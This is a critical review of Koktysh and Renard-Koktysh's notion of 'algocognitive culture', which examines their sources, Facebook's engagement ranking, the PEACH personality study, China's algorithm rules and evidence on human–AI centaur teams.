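Algocognitive culture is one in which algorithms increasingly shape what people perceive, think and do. Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh describe a gradual process in which algorithms make daily life easier and, by doing so, bring it under "soft control". For example, a news feed saves its users the trouble of searching but also determines what they hear about.

The origin of the term is unclear. In the Russian original of their article, Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh write that it was already widespread in English and cite "Lavelock 2019". This seems to be a misspelling of James Lovelock, the British scientist who published *Novacene* that year. Elsewhere in the article, they credit him only with "novacene", his name for a coming age. They don't credit Karelov with the term either.

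The related term "algorithmic culture" has a clearer history. Regina Penner, a philosopher in Chelyabinsk, traces it to Alexander Galloway's 2006 book on video games. Galloway argued that to win a game such as *Civilization*, players must learn its algorithm and adapt their moves to it. In 2015 the American scholar Ted Striphas applied the idea to everyday computing, where people hand machines cultural work such as choosing what to watch. Penner adds that in Russia the phrase had mostly meant a pupil's knowledge of the steps for solving a set exercise.

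Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh cite Karelov for more specific points. The first is from a Yandex Zen article of 28 June 2021, in which he wrote that social status in the online world, which had expanded greatly during the pandemic, depended on likes and followers and no longer on money and power. They add that radical positions win followers more easily than balanced ones, and cite a study of 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets in which attacks on political opponents were much more likely to be shared than plain expressions of emotion. They also describe Facebook's December 2017 change to its news feed, which gave a post one point for a like, five for an angry reaction, and 15 or 30 for a repost. Posts that started quarrels therefore reached more people than posts that readers merely enjoyed.

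They then explain that followers convert easily into money, influence and power, which weakens the contrast they take from Karelov. If likes can bring the old kinds of status, they are more a new route to money and power than a replacement for them.

Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh also rely on Karelov's channel for an experiment with PEACH, a smartphone app that used a chatbot, a diary and reminders to coach people who wanted to change their personality. They report that in three months the traits of 1,523 volunteers changed "beyond recognition", and conclude that someone could reprogram large parts of a foreign society. The changes in the study itself (Stieger and colleagues, 2021) were much smaller. People who wanted more of a trait rated themselves about half a standard deviation higher afterwards, roughly a move from the middle of a group to its 70th percentile. Friends and relatives noticed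 a smaller change in these people, and no statistically significant change in those who wanted less of a trait. The volunteers had also chosen their own goals, so the study is poor evidence that anyone can change people against their will. Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh give only a general link to the channel, so it isn't clear whether the exaggeration was Karelov's or theirs.

The third idea they borrow is Karelov's "triple cultural fracture", meaning the rise of a culture of surveillance, a culture of post-truth and a "cancel culture" that ostracises people who cross lines drawn by activists. The title of his article on the subject refers to a 4,400% increase in girls wanting to become men. That figure comes from referrals of girls to England's gender identity service, which rose from 40 to 1,806 a year over about eight years. The increase starts from a very small number and counts only referrals,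 so it can't show how many girls wanted this in either year.

### From culture to state security

Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh wrote as political scientists at MGIMO, the university of the Russian foreign ministry, and their main subject was the security of states. They call a society "cognitively vulnerable" when many of its members accept values imposed from outside without examining them. Their main example is the 2020 protests in Belarus, where they say outsiders steered the crowd through smartphones and Telegram.

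Their own account contains evidence against this. The Belarusian authorities slowed the mobile internet and at times blocked it, yet the protests went on for months. If commands sent to phones had been driving the crowd, cutting off the phones should have had a greater effect. The article also includes little about what angered the protesters, above all a presidential election they believed the government had rigged.

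Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh admire China's remedy. In August 2021 China's internet regulator published draft rules for recommendation algorithms, which required companies to promote "mainstream" values, fight fake news and keep harmful content away from teenagers. Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh describe this as the nationalisation of algorithms, but the final rules, which took effect in March 2022, regulated the algorithms without transferring their ownership. They think other states that value their sovereignty will find this approach attractive but hard to copy. They also want people to have a strong social identity. They argue that just as any number of lines pass through one point but only one passes through two, a person anchored in a group as well as in himself is harder to sway.

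The argument for state control is their own. The passages they take from Karelov are observations about status, personality and culture, and none reaches that conclusion. The argument also fits badly with his 2018 chapter, where he treats the merging of state and business as one of the forces behind the arms race. Someone could hold both views, since a government might regulate news feeds without drafting AI companies into military work. But a state that controls what its citizens see can more easily persuade them that a rival is dangerous. Penner, who shares much of the worry about algorithms, looks for the answer in people's capacity to reflect on what algorithms do to them, and in public mechanisms that bring criticism and ethical judgement back into digital life.

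### Do centaurs work?

The centaur, or human–AI team, is a more hopeful picture of life with algorithms, and a natural one for Karelov as the founder of Witology. The idea comes from chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer, and in 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Their skill was knowing which program to trust in which position. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little.

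Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested the idea more widely in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. They fell furthest behind on decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, and did better when the task was to create something.

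The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. People who were good at the task could tell when the AI was wrong, while the others overruled it when it was right.

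The experiments used systems much weaker than today's. The machine is now the stronger partner at more tasks, so the second pattern matters more. If the alien-intelligence claim is right, people and machines make different mistakes, which helps a team because each can catch what the other misses. But people judge a colleague's reliability by what people find hard, and this misleads them when the colleague is a machine.
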